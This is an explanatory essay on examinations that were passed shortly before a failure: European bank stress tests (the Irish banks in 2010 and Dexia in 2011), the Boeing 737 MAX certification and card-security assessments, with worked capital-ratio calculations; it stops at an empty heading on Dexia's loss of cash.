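# Stress tests and certifications that were passed shortly before failure: European banks, the Boeing 737 MAX and data breaches

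## What stress tests, certificates and security assessments permit

On 15 July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European Union's stress test, a calculation of how much capital each large bank would have left after two bad years. Dexia announced that evening, in the headline of its press release *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l'échelon de l'Union européenne* (2011), that it needed no additional capital. Just over twelve weeks later, on 10 October, Dexia (2011) announced that Belgium, France and Luxembourg would guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

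Examiners check banks, aircraft designs and the computer networks of companies that handle card payments against a standard. A pass is a result at or above the mark the examiner set, and it lets the holder proceed. Two Irish banks passed the 2010 European stress test four months before Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Boeing 737 MAX got its American certificate in March 2017, and by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Thieves stole card numbers from several companies soon after an assessor had found that their security met the standard.

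These cases were chosen because a disaster followed the pass, so they cannot show how often a pass misleads. That would require counting the passes that no disaster followed as well. The European Banking Authority, which ran Dexia's test, published the results in its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). Eight of 90 banks ended below the pass mark, and Dexia was among the other 82. These cases are still useful for seeing what the examiners looked at and what they left out, because investigators went through the papers after the disasters. Hardly anyone does that for a bank that stayed open.

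A false negative is a dangerous case that a test fails to flag. The examiner may have measured the right thing badly, with poor data or too mild an assumption, or the danger may have been outside the test's scope, meaning the risks, systems and period it covers. More careful measurement would help with bad data, but not with a risk that nobody set out to measure. A pass provides no information about anything outside the scope.

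### Bank stress tests

A bank lends out far more money than its owners have put in. The owners' money, together with the profits the bank has kept, makes up most of its capital, which takes the losses first when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators compare that capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets. To get these, the bank multiplies each asset by a regulatory weight for its supposed riskiness and adds up the results. A loan to a company may count in full, a mortgage for about a third of its value, and a government bond for nothing at all. Then:

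capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The tier 1 ratio has loss-absorbing capital as the numerator of this fraction. The core tier 1 ratio counts only the highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Across the banks in the 2011 test, tier 1 capital was 17% larger than core tier 1 capital.

An invented bank has capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, so its capital ratio is 10%. The test applies an adverse scenario, a hypothetical shock such as a recession with falling house prices, and the bank loses 3. Its ratio falls to 7%, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is 6%. But if the recession also makes the surviving borrowers riskier, their risk weights go up. If this raises risk-weighted assets to 120, the remaining capital of 7 gives a ratio of only 5.8%, and the bank fails.

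In the European tests, the banks did most of the calculations themselves. The European Central Bank drew up the adverse scenario, which in the 2011 test put the economy four percentage points below the baseline forecast. Each bank estimated the effect on its own loans and earnings over two years, assuming that its balance sheet stayed the same size and its managers did not react. National supervisors and then the European Banking Authority challenged the figures, over three rounds of submissions that changed some results materially. The Authority still relied on the national authorities and the banks to judge the quality of the loans. Bad loans and similar losses lowered the average capital ratio by 3.6 percentage points, while earnings before those losses raised it by 3.3 points. An optimistic estimate of ordinary income could therefore improve a bank's result nearly as much as an optimistic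 estimate of defaults.

Somebody also has to choose the pass mark. For 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the European Banking Authority, chose a tier 1 ratio of 6%, when the legal minimum was 4%. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) explains that the 6% figure served only for that exercise and was not a target for any particular bank. It also warns that the results were not forecasts. For 2011 the pass mark became a ratio of 5% on a stricter measure, core tier 1.

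The calculation above concerns solvency, which means having assets worth more than one's debts. Liquidity means having the cash to pay debts as they fall due. A bank can run out of cash while its accounts still show plenty of capital. If the invented bank has borrowed 40 from lenders who demand it back next month, it must find 40 in cash, an amount the calculation doesn't include. The two problems worsen each other, since a bank that has to sell assets quickly tends to sell them at a loss. CEBS said explicitly that the 2010 exercise did not directly test liquidity. The 2011 scenario raised banks' borrowing costs, which reduced their profits, but this is much less severe than lenders refusing to lend.

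### Aircraft certificates

An aircraft's basic document is its type certificate, a regulator's approval of the design. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. A separate production certificate allows the manufacturer to build duplicates. Each individual aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which requires the FAA to find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in a condition for safe operation. The textbook chapter in GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* points out that the type certificate alone does not authorise anyone to fly.

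In practice, though, most of the assurance that an aircraft is safe comes from the approval of its design. The check on a newly built aircraft is largely a check that it matches that design. If the approved design has a fault, every aircraft built to it will have the same fault and still match the design.

A manufacturer that alters an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. Elwell (2019), then acting head of the FAA, told the US Senate in his testimony, *The State of Airline Safety*, that the agency had added the MAX to a certificate first issued in 1967. Certification took five years and included 297 flight tests. Some of them covered functions of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

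The manufacturer must show through analysis, laboratory tests and flights that its design complies, and the FAA must decide whether it has done so. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's own employees make some of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. FAA's *Delegated Organizations* summarises the law that allows this. The agency can delegate examination, testing and inspection to a qualified private person. Whole companies can also hold this authority, and 79 organisations did when Elwell testified.

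The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers mainly because it lacks the staff to do it all itself. AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) reported Elwell's estimate that ending the practice would require 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. The FAA says its whole aircraft certification service now employs a little over 1,300 people. The agency also argues that delegation expands the expertise available to it and keeps American manufacturers competitive with foreign ones, whose regulators have similar arrangements. Elwell added that delegation gives applicants more control over their schedules, which benefits manufacturers but has no obvious connection with safety.

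The FAA rejects the term "self-certification" because it decides what to delegate and supervises those who do the work. It also says it stays directly involved with novel features. Still, the company waiting for a finding pays the employee who makes it on the regulator's behalf. The estimate of 10,000 staff explains why a regulator would accept that arrangement, but it is not evidence that company employees make the same findings as the regulator's own staff would.

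### Compliance assessments and penetration tests

Companies use two different kinds of computer security examination, and a headline about a firm that "passed its security test" may refer to either. In a compliance assessment, an assessor checks whether an organisation meets a written security standard at one point in time. The most important standard for thefts of card numbers is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which Visa, Mastercard and the other large card networks impose on shops and payment firms. Its many requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and installing critical software fixes within a month. The assessor reads documents, interviews staff, inspects the settings on a sample of machines, and records whether the company meets each requirement.

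A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to break into a system with the tools a criminal might use and report the weaknesses found. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in a testing guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, name finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as separate purposes. A company may have every policy a standard requires and still have a forgotten server that a tester can easily break into, while testers may fail to break into a company that breaches many of the standard's requirements. The card standard requires regular penetration tests, but the compliance assessor's job is to confirm that somebody competent ran the test and that the company fixed the weaknesses it found.

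Unlike a bank stress test, a penetration test usually has no pass mark. It produces a list of weaknesses, and a short list may mean strong defences or just a brief test. *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the test to a visit to the doctor, who looks for high blood pressure before it does any harm. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a page for software testers, compares it to a financial audit. On that view, a company should find weaknesses mainly through its own staff's daily work and use outside testers to check that the work is done properly. The audit comparison probably better describes what a clean report is worth, because testers can only sample a large network in a week or two.

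Both kinds of examination also go out of date faster than most. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the government of New South Wales, notes that technology which was secure at installation can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. A correct finding can therefore become wrong within days, even if the company has changed nothing.

### Informing, reassuring and permitting

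A pass can inform people about the thing examined, reassure people who have not studied the evidence, and serve as permission. It does some of these without the others more often than one might expect.

Along with the 2011 stress test results, the European Banking Authority had the banks publish their holdings of government debt in enough detail for outsiders to try harsher scenarios of their own. For an analyst who did this, a bank's pass was among the least useful parts of the release. The authority itself judged that getting every bank above 5% was "necessary but not sufficient", and it warned that a worsening debt crisis could cut banks off from funding.

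Reassurance was an official purpose of the European bank stress tests. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*, which reported that both Belgian banks had passed, described the test's assumptions and methods as "intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested". This purpose puts an examiner in an awkward position, because confidence suffers if many banks fail, but people suspect that the test was easy if almost none do. The European Central Bank had already responded to that suspicion in July 2010, when, as MNI reported, it said that the results confirmed the resilience of the banking system and that the small need for new capital was no sign of easy conditions. In 2011, with Dexia close to collapse, the European Banking Authority's chairman, Andrea Enria, told a committee of the European Parliament that "we did not manage to reassure markets",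 according to City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

Permission differs from both because it changes what the examined party may do, whether or not anyone believes the result. It was strongest for the aircraft. American airlines could not carry passengers on the 737 MAX until the FAA certified it, and then they could fill every seat. Some AI developers now make a model's release depend in a similar way on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. The card standard works more like a licence that must be renewed. A company that satisfies its assessor can keep processing card payments, while one that does not risks fines and, in the last resort, losing the right to take cards.

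For the banks, the permission was weaker. Dexia did not need to pass the stress test to stay open, but passing spared a bank a demand for new capital. The European Banking Authority recommended that supervisors obtain a plan by 15 October 2011 from every bank whose capital ratio fell below 5% in the test, and see it carried out by the end of the year. It also asked for action from banks that had passed but were close to 5% and held a lot of debt from governments in trouble. This request did not apply to Dexia, whose ratio under the adverse scenario was 10.4%, more than twice the threshold.

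## The 2010 European stress test and the Irish banks

A year before Dexia passed the European stress test, Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, passed the previous round. On 23 July 2010 CEBS published results for 91 banks, which held about 65% of the EU's banking assets. Seven fell short of the pass mark, a tier 1 ratio of 6%, by a combined €3.5 billion. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that they were Germany's Hypo Real Estate, Greece's ATEbank and five Spanish savings banks.

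The Irish supervisor announced the same day that AIB and Bank of Ireland needed no capital beyond what it had demanded in March, according to a statement in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010). On 28 November, as Ireland was turning to the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue, the supervisor announced that AIB still had to raise €9.8 billion and Bank of Ireland €2.2 billion.

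### Who calculated what

The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote the economic scenarios and estimated, for each country, how much more likely borrowers would be to default and how much a bank would lose when they did. CEBS supplied the shocks to share prices, exchange rates and other market prices. National supervisors supplied the falls in property prices for their own countries, because Europe had no consistent property data.

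Most of the large cross-border banks ran the scenarios through their own models. For simpler banks, supervisors usually scaled up their own default and loss figures for the end of 2009 by the ECB's percentages. The supervisors then challenged the results. CEBS compared the results across countries and called a meeting to review the parameters, but each national supervisor remained responsible for running the test.

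The Central Bank of Ireland chose one of the most important Irish assumptions and also checked the results. There is little sign that it used this position to help its banks. It said in a statement, reproduced by the Australian news site Crikey, that it had applied higher loss rates to property loans than CEBS required, using rates from its own March review of the banks. Matthew Elderfield, the central bank's head of financial regulation, called this "a severe stress level" in The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*.

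### What the test assumed about Ireland

In the adverse scenario, Irish GDP fell by 2.1% in 2010 and grew by 1.0% in 2011. The benchmark forecast was a fall of 1.4% in 2010 and growth of 2.6% in 2011. The economy had shrunk by 7.1% in 2009, so even the adverse scenario resembled a delayed recovery.

The property assumptions were harsher, at least for the first year. Assuming the property annex lists countries in the same order as the annex on economic growth, the adverse scenario had Irish house prices falling by 17% in 2010 and another 5% in 2011, or 21% over the two years. Commercial property prices fell by 17% and then 8%, or 24% over the two years.

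In the adverse scenario, the ECB estimated a surprisingly small rise in Irish defaults. The probability of default on an Irish home loan was only 3.6% higher in 2011 than at the end of 2009, compared with 20.8% higher in the euro area as a whole. (These are relative changes, so a 5% chance of default would become about 5.2%.) For Irish companies the increase was 21.7%, against 61.3% for the euro area. The ECB's models linked defaults to growth, unemployment and long-term interest rates, and they probably predicted little further damage because Ireland had already been through a very deep recession. That is reasonable if the figures for the end of 2009 already showed the damage from the recession. If they didn't, the estimates for 2011 would be too low as well. The Central Bank's own loss rates replaced these estimates only for property development and investment loans.

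CEBS assumed that Irish government bonds would lose 12.8% of their value by the end of 2011, the third-largest cut after Greece and Portugal. The ECB derived the cut from a rise in yields, the return investors demand for lending to a government. When yields rise, the market price of existing bonds falls. An official question-and-answer sheet on the website of Malta's financial regulator, MFSA (2019), compared the size of this shock to market conditions at the peak of the Greek crisis in early May 2010. The ECB added 0.3 percentage points on average. Much of the shock had therefore already happened about eleven weeks before the results came out.

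### What CEBS left out

Because CEBS worked from market yields, it ruled out a government default. It also cut bond values only in a bank's trading book, the securities it holds to sell. It applied no loss to government bonds in the banking book, where a bank kept bonds it meant to hold until repayment.

AIB (2010), the bank's own announcement, lists €4,136 million of Irish government bonds, all in the banking book, where CEBS did not apply its 12.8% cut. The cut would have cost AIB about €529 million before tax. AIB's margin above the pass mark was €352 million, so it would have failed if CEBS had applied the cut to all government bonds. Bank of Ireland, with €1.18 billion of Irish government debt and a margin of €933 million, would still have passed.

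There is a reasonable argument for the exemption, since a bank that keeps a bond until the government repays it loses nothing when the market price dips, and Ireland never had to restructure its debt. But lenders deciding in the autumn of 2010 whether to leave money in AIB could not know that Ireland would avoid restructuring, and they could read in the disclosures how much Irish debt the bank held.

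CEBS came closest to testing liquidity by assuming that three-month interest rates would rise by 1.25 percentage points, to represent tension between banks. The spread on three-month loans between banks had risen by nearly two percentage points just after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The assumed rise made borrowing more expensive, but every bank in the exercise could still borrow.

The test also omitted Anglo Irish Bank, a state-owned property lender. CEBS added banks in each country in descending order of size until it had covered at least half of the banking sector, and AIB and Bank of Ireland were enough to meet that threshold. Patrick Honohan, the governor of the Central Bank, had expected from the start that Anglo would produce most of the country's banking losses. The state had guaranteed the debts of all three banks in 2008, so Anglo's losses weakened the guarantor on which AIB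 and Bank of Ireland relied.

### How AIB and Bank of Ireland passed

AIB's published figures don't add up to a pass unless one includes money that it did not yet have. It started with €8,542 million of tier 1 capital at the end of 2009. Over two years of the adverse scenario, before the extra shock to government bonds, it would earn €901 million, lose €9,829 million on loans and lose €20 million on trading:

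8,542 + 901 − 9,829 − 20 = −406

Yet AIB reported tier 1 capital of €5,305 million at the end of the scenario, about €5.7 billion more. Tax relief on the losses could explain some of the difference, but most of it was presumably new capital, because CEBS counted any capital raising or asset sale that a bank had announced before 1 July 2010. AIB planned to raise €7.4 billion by December by selling its stakes in a Polish and an American bank, selling its UK business, and issuing shares that the state would help to underwrite. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that AIB passed on the basis that it would raise this sum.

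The same rule also affected the ratio's denominator, risk-weighted assets. AIB's fell from €121.6 billion to €73.8 billion, as one would expect if the bank sold those businesses and transferred its property loans to the state. As a result, its tier 1 ratio rose from 7.0% to 7.2% in the adverse scenario. The additional government-debt shock then reduced it to 6.5%.

Counting the planned capital was defensible. The Irish government backed the share issue, so the money was likely to arrive. But AIB's pass then depended partly on the Irish state's credit, which the test assumed would hold.

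Bank of Ireland's pass was sounder. In March its supervisor had told it to raise €2.66 billion, and by June it had raised €2.9 billion. In the official result, which the finance blog Calculated Risk (2010) quoted, its ratio fell from 9.2% to 7.6%, and to 7.1% after the government-debt shock.

People took some comfort from the results. The ECB (2010) called the exercise "comprehensive and rigorous", and Brian Lenihan, the Irish finance minister, said it vindicated the capital targets from March. Before the results were published, Honohan had predicted in The Irish Times' *Stress tests conducted on AIB, BoI* that they would reassure the markets about the banks' health. On the next trading day AIB's shares rose by as much as 5.4% and Bank of Ireland's by about 3.6%, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. The cost of insuring Bank of Ireland's debt against default also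 fell, by 0.23 percentage points. These movements were modest, and AIB's investors may have been pleased mainly that nobody had asked the bank for still more capital.

### From the pass to the rescue

The first bad news came from the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), a state agency that bought the banks' property development loans. NAMA paid less than the borrowers owed, and the bank took the difference, which officials called a haircut, as a loss. NAMA bought the loans in batches, or tranches, and had valued only a few loans when the Central Bank set its capital targets in March.

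By the end of September, NAMA had estimated haircuts for all the remaining loans of AIB and Bank of Ireland, and they were higher than on the earlier tranches. On 30 September the Central Bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion. Bank of Ireland already had enough capital to absorb the higher haircuts. The same day, the Central Bank estimated that Anglo would need €29.3 billion of capital from the state in total, of which the government had already paid in €23 billion, and that it could need another €5 billion under severe stress. NAMA had bought Anglo's first two tranches at an average discount of 58% and expected 67% on the rest.

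The banks also had to replace a large amount of borrowing in September, when the initial period of the state guarantee ended and many of their debts fell due. Honohan later called this the funding cliff. As private lenders withdrew, the banks turned to emergency liquidity assistance, which consists of loans from the national central bank to banks that cannot get enough cash elsewhere. The loans kept the banks open but worried the ECB, whose officials increasingly wanted the Irish government to borrow abroad so that the banks could repay them.

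By 4 November investors were demanding over five percentage points more on Irish ten-year government bonds than on the benchmark, and depositors were leaving faster. Honohan concluded that Ireland could no longer safely put off applying for a rescue. On 17 November customers withdrew €900 million of retail deposits, far more than on any other day. Full negotiations opened in Dublin the next day, and Honohan gave a radio interview that morning to calm depositors. The programme that followed set aside up to €35 billion for the banks.

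The Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) pointed out that the two Irish banks waiting for bailouts had passed the test in July, four months earlier.

### The assumption that broke

The best account of what went wrong is Honohan's written statement to the Irish parliament's banking inquiry five years later, *Major banking decisions in Ireland during the financial crisis* (Honohan, 2015). He explained that the Central Bank had to set capital targets in March 2010 with valuations for only a small part of the loans going to NAMA. The Central Bank assumed that the first tranche was representative and added no buffer in case later ones were worse. It then used the same loss rates for property loans in the European test.

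Honohan explained the reasoning in his oral evidence to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2015). The first tranche contained the biggest loans, which had gone to the most extravagant developers, and he thought these would be the worst, so applying the first tranche's losses to everything else seemed cautious. The smaller developers' loans turned out to be worse still, and the later tranches added €8 billion of losses across the banks.

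The €3 billion that AIB had to find in September was more than eight times its margin in the July test. The Central Bank had kept its capital target unchanged, so the new requirement came from higher loss estimates. The Irish loss rates in the July test were already much more severe than those CEBS generally required, so the test would have underestimated losses even more if the Central Bank had followed the European instructions exactly.

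Honohan says that the Central Bank considered adding a buffer. At first he wanted to give the banks more capital than anyone could think necessary, a standard remedy in a banking crisis. But only the government could provide the money, and the range of possible losses was very wide. In his view, announcing a sum large enough to cover the largest possible losses would have immediately destroyed confidence in the government's finances and forced Ireland to turn to the IMF. The Central Bank chose the smaller figure, knowing that it might prove too low.

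The Central Bank had reason to fear the consequences of a demanding result, and that fear influenced how much capital it asked for, which is much more troubling than a forecasting error. Calling the outcome dishonest would be too strong, because the Central Bank had resisted pressure from the banks over the losses it did include. The banks' managers wrote what Honohan described as very tough letters, objecting that it had extrapolated from a handful of valuations. They also thought its estimate of 5% losses on home loans was ridiculous.

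Nobody had checked the loans one by one, either, so the July test calculated how much worse things could get from a starting point that nobody had properly examined. Honohan accepted some responsibility for the missing check. When he took office in September 2009, he believed people who told him that accountants had already analysed the large loans and that the banks' computer systems could not produce the information for a fuller review. Sweden's central bank governor told him early on that he hoped Ireland was getting BlackRock, the American investment firm, to look at the loans. Honohan told the inquiry that he should have taken the governor more seriously.

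### Bad luck, or a sovereign crisis?

Some evidence supports the view that the banks were sound enough at the time of the July test and that a later crisis in government debt brought them down. In the adverse scenario, the yield on Irish ten-year bonds reached 6.7% at the end of 2010 and 7.8% a year later. The actual yield passed 8% in November 2010, so within four months it was higher than the scenario's figure for the end of 2011. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) describes how the debt crisis reduced confidence from mid-2010, and how lenders withdrew their money when it fell due even though the state had guaranteed it.

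Bank of Ireland is the best example for this defence. It could absorb the higher NAMA haircuts in September without new capital, but the banking system it belonged to still came to depend on emergency loans.

The defence is weak for AIB. NAMA told the same inquiry that it valued the property behind the loans as of 30 November 2009 throughout, and itself absorbed the effect of the further 25% to 30% decline (Oireachtas, 2015). The higher haircuts of August and September 2010 therefore did not reflect a fall in property prices after the test. Those losses were already in AIB's loan book on 23 July, but nobody had measured them yet. NAMA also paid €31.8 billion for the loans it bought from all the banks, €5.6 billion more than private buyers would have paid, so the haircuts understated how much value the loans had lost on the open market.

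Ireland needed a rescue even though the second recession that the test was supposed to simulate did not happen. In March 2011, the Central Bank estimated that Irish GDP had fallen by 0.2% in 2010, which was better than the test's benchmark forecast and far better than its adverse one.

House prices fell by more than the adverse scenario assumed. The Central Bank estimated a fall of 15.5% for 2010 and later reported one of 16.7% for 2011, which together make about 30%, compared with 21% in the scenario. The estate agents Knight Frank, quoted by ForexLive, put the 2010 fall at 10.8%, which would make the two-year total about 26%. On either figure, the 2010 fall was within the scenario's 17% for that year, so the excess came in 2011, too late to explain the rescue in November 2010. Commercial property fell by about 23% over the two years, almost exactly as much as in the adverse scenario.

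The banks' losses also contributed to the sovereign crisis. The state eventually spent about €64 billion on the banks before any recoveries, and investors could see in September that the bill for Anglo alone was approaching €30 billion. But the government also had a large budget deficit of its own, and when Honohan announced the September figures, he said that most of the necessary budget correction arose from other sources. Bank losses weakened the state, which made its guarantee less convincing, and depositors and lenders left the banks. CEBS had excluded every step of this process by leaving out Anglo, government default and the loss of funding.

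The test therefore missed AIB's weakness mainly because the supervisor measured the right risk with an unrepresentative sample, and better loan data would have revealed it in July. Bank of Ireland's difficulties in 2010 came more from risks outside the scope of the test, so better loan data would probably not have shown that it was about to lose its funding.

### The March 2011 retest

The rescue agreement required a new and much more thorough test. The Central Bank hired BlackRock Solutions to estimate losses at four banks, using data on individual loans: AIB, Bank of Ireland, EBS Building Society and Irish Life & Permanent. Honohan remembered the cost as €20 million or €30 million. Some of the banks struggled to produce the data, but enough of it existed.

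BlackRock projected losses over the whole life of the loans, as far ahead as 2040. In the stress scenario they came to €43.1 billion, or €40.1 billion excluding the loans that the banks were to sell. The Central Bank counted €27.7 billion of this in the three years to the end of 2013. Its method, which was stricter than normal accounting, included losses on loans that would default in that period but whose final cost would only become clear later.

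The Central Bank of Ireland then worked out how much capital the four banks would have left. In billions of euros, they started with 13.3 of core tier 1 capital, had already set aside 9.9 for bad loans, would earn 3.9 before losses, and gained 3.5 from other adjustments. Against this stood the loan losses and another 13.2 of losses from selling assets:

13.3 + 9.9 + 3.9 + 3.5 − 27.7 − 13.2 = −10.3

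Under the stress scenario, the four banks together would have had capital of minus €10.3 billion without new money. They needed to have €8.4 billion to meet the required core tier 1 ratio of 6%, so the shortfall was €18.7 billion. The Central Bank added a buffer of €5.3 billion, partly for losses after 2013, bringing the total to €24.0 billion. AIB needed €13.3 billion, Bank of Ireland €5.2 billion, Irish Life & Permanent €4.0 billion and EBS €1.5 billion.

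The table below shows the successive demands on the two banks that passed in July 2010. Later demands include sums that a bank had not yet raised, so adding the rows would count those sums more than once.

| Date | AIB | Bank of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010, Irish review | €7.4 billion | €2.66 billion |
| July 2010, European test | nothing further; margin of €352 million | nothing further; margin of €933 million |
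| September 2010, after new NAMA haircuts | another €3 billion | nothing further |
| November 2010, rescue programme | €9.8 billion still to raise | €2.2 billion still to raise |
| March 2011, retest with BlackRock | €13.3 billion | €5.2 billion |

Not all of the difference between the July 2010 and March 2011 results came from losses that the first test had missed. The November figures rose largely because the Central Bank raised its target from 8% core tier 1 to at least 12%. Asset sales contributed almost half as much to the retest's total as bad loans did. The banks had to sell those assets to depend less on borrowed money, and the 2010 test had assumed no such programme. Asked whether Ireland had put in too much capital after the retest, Honohan answered that the later NAMA losses accounted for €8 billion of the additional €17 billion and that some of the remaining €9 billion was definitely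 justified.

The retest's estimates of home loan losses were close to the 5% that the Central Bank had assumed in March 2010, a figure the banks had ridiculed. Based on BlackRock's work, the estimates across the four banks were 4.1% in the base case and 6.7% under stress. The stress estimate was 9.9% at AIB but only 3.9% at Bank of Ireland. For AIB's remaining commercial property loans, the stress estimate was 26.2%.

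The European Banking Authority's own test in the summer of 2011 produced similar results. Under its adverse scenario, the Irish banks had a core tier 1 ratio of −0.1% without the new capital and 9.8% with it.

The retest could be so much harsher partly because the data was better and partly because the rescue programme had already set money aside. In March 2010 a very large capital demand might have left the government unable to borrow in the bond market, but a year later it had already lost that access. There was still a limit to how harsh the retest could be, because Honohan believed that the state's debts would probably become unsustainable if the banks needed the full €35 billion.

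The Central Bank of Ireland's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2012) compared the projections with results up to the end of June 2012, halfway through the three years. The banks had already recognised 112% of the new loan losses projected for the whole period in the base case and 63% of those in the stress case. House prices were 49% below their peak, compared with 54% in the base case and 58% under stress. Losses on asset sales were €3.4 billion, far below either projection, although some sales had yet to take place. New accounting guidelines had made the banks record loan losses earlier, so the 112% probably exaggerates how far the base case fell short. The banks were about halfway between the two scenarios before counting the new capital, which put them €9.2 billion above the minimum.

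## The 2011 European stress test and Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which had recently replaced CEBS, was preparing its first stress test while BlackRock was reviewing the Irish banks' loans. It published the method on 18 March 2011 and the results on 15 July. Dexia got one of the best results in Europe but ran out of cash by October.

### What the EBA changed

To pass, banks now needed a core tier 1 ratio of at least 5%. This measure excluded hybrid instruments, which are part debt and part share capital and had counted in 2010. The test also assumed a deeper recession, with a shock to EU output of four percentage points over two years, compared with three in 2010, according to EBA (2011), a set of questions and answers for the public. Banks had to assume that their borrowing would become more expensive, especially in countries whose governments were in trouble, and that they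 could not pass the whole cost on to customers.

The March method applied price falls in government bonds only to the trading book, as in 2010, because the capital rules largely disregarded short-term price changes in the banking book. But it also told banks to treat government bonds in the banking book like other loans and to make provisions where appropriate, meaning that they set money aside for expected losses. Some banks then used approaches that were inconsistent with the method, and in June the EBA issued additional guidance, which set a minimum for these provisions. The minimum depended on the government's credit rating:

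expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default

The European Banking Authority assumed that government bonds with the lowest rating short of default had a 36.15% probability of default and would lose 40% of their value if they defaulted, so a bank holding €100 of these bonds had to set aside about €15. Across all 90 banks, provisions for government debt came to €11.5 billion, about 3% of all provisions in the adverse scenario.

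The EBA still assumed that no government would default, in line with the EU's commitment to prevent it. It also left out liquidity, which supervisors were examining in a separate review for their own use. Analysts and investors had told the EBA that they cared far more about full disclosure of banks' holdings of government debt than about a harsher shock, and the EBA published those holdings by country, maturity and accounting category.

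Based on their December 2010 balance sheets, 20 banks would have ended the test below 5%, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. The EBA let banks count capital raised by the end of April 2011, and they raised about €50 billion, partly to prepare for the test. With that capital included, eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, and another 16 ended between 5% and 6%. Getting banks to raise this capital was probably the test's most useful effect. Dexia raised none because it was already far above 5%.

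### How 12.1% became 3.1%

Dexia started with €17,002 million of core tier 1 capital and €140,835 million of risk-weighted assets:

17,002 ÷ 140,835 = 12.1%

After two years of the adverse scenario, it would have €15,204 million of capital and €146,439 million of risk-weighted assets:

15,204 ÷ 146,439 = 10.4%

The average for all banks was 7.7%, and only 18 of the 90 ended above 10%. Dexia had €7.9 billion more capital than it needed to pass. In its press release, Dexia described the assumptions as very cautious, especially those about government debt, local authorities and the cost of funding.

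The same document gives Dexia's total assets at the end of 2010 as €548,135 million. Dividing capital by that figure gives a much lower ratio:

17,002 ÷ 548,135 = 3.1%

Dexia's capital was 12.1% of its risk-weighted assets, but those were only 26% of its total assets. A loss of about 3.1% (12.1% × 26%) on everything Dexia owned would therefore have used up its capital.

Dexia's risk weights were low because it specialised in lending to local governments and also held €57.5 billion of direct claims on central and local governments. To meet a 5% pass mark, a bank needs €50 million of capital for a €1 billion company loan with a weight of 100%, €10 million for a loan of the same size to a town with a weight of 20%, and none for a government bond with a weight of zero. Loans to companies and households, which usually carry higher weights, made up only about a quarter of Dexia's credit exposures.

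There is a case for these low weights. *Dexia* (2013), an investigation by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, gives the fullest account of the bank's later history. It notes that local authorities can raise taxes and that French ones must budget for repaying their loans. Many people also assume that the state would rescue them, although the auditors call this debatable. Missed repayments by French towns did not cause Dexia's failure. But low default risk does not ensure that a bank can easily borrow the money to hold an asset for 20 years, and a low weight lets the bank hold a great deal of that asset on very little capital.

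Two other features of the calculation helped Dexia. One was that it included asset sales Dexia had agreed with the European Commission in return for state aid. The EBA otherwise assumed that balance sheets would stay unchanged, but it made an exception for such plans. In the adverse scenario, the sales removed €20.3 billion of risk-weighted assets and reduced capital by only €327 million. Without them, Dexia's capital ratio would have ended at 9.3%.

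The other was much more important. Dexia's capital included an adjustment of €9,369 million for changes in the value of securities classed as available for sale. The market value of these securities had fallen, but the capital rules let the bank leave out the unrealised losses. Deducting them lowers the starting ratio to 5.4%. If the losses stayed the same, the ratio after the adverse scenario is 4.0%, and Dexia fails the test.

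| Measure of Dexia's capital | End of 2010 | After the adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Published core tier 1 ratio | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Without the agreed asset sales | 12.1% | 9.3% |
| With unrealised losses deducted | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Capital divided by total assets | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Leaving out unrealised losses on bonds is reasonable for a bank that can wait for repayment, but a bank that has to sell a bond or borrow against it can raise no more than its market value that day. Dexia's capital was therefore adequate only as long as the bank could keep borrowing.

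The test did not include a government default, but adding the later cut to Greek debt would still have left Dexia above the 5% pass mark. Among nine large European banks that the Cour des comptes compared, Dexia had the most southern European and Irish government debt relative to its capital. It disclosed €3.5 billion of Greek debt. In February 2012 the euro area's finance ministers settled on a 53.5% cut, which would have cost about €1.9 billion on that holding. Subtracting this from Dexia's stressed capital gives a capital ratio of about 9.1%. Dexia held €22.7 billion of Greek, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt and no Irish debt. In a reverse stress test, which works backwards from failure, these holdings would have had to lose about 35% of their total value to bring the ratio down to 5%.

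### How Dexia ran out of cash

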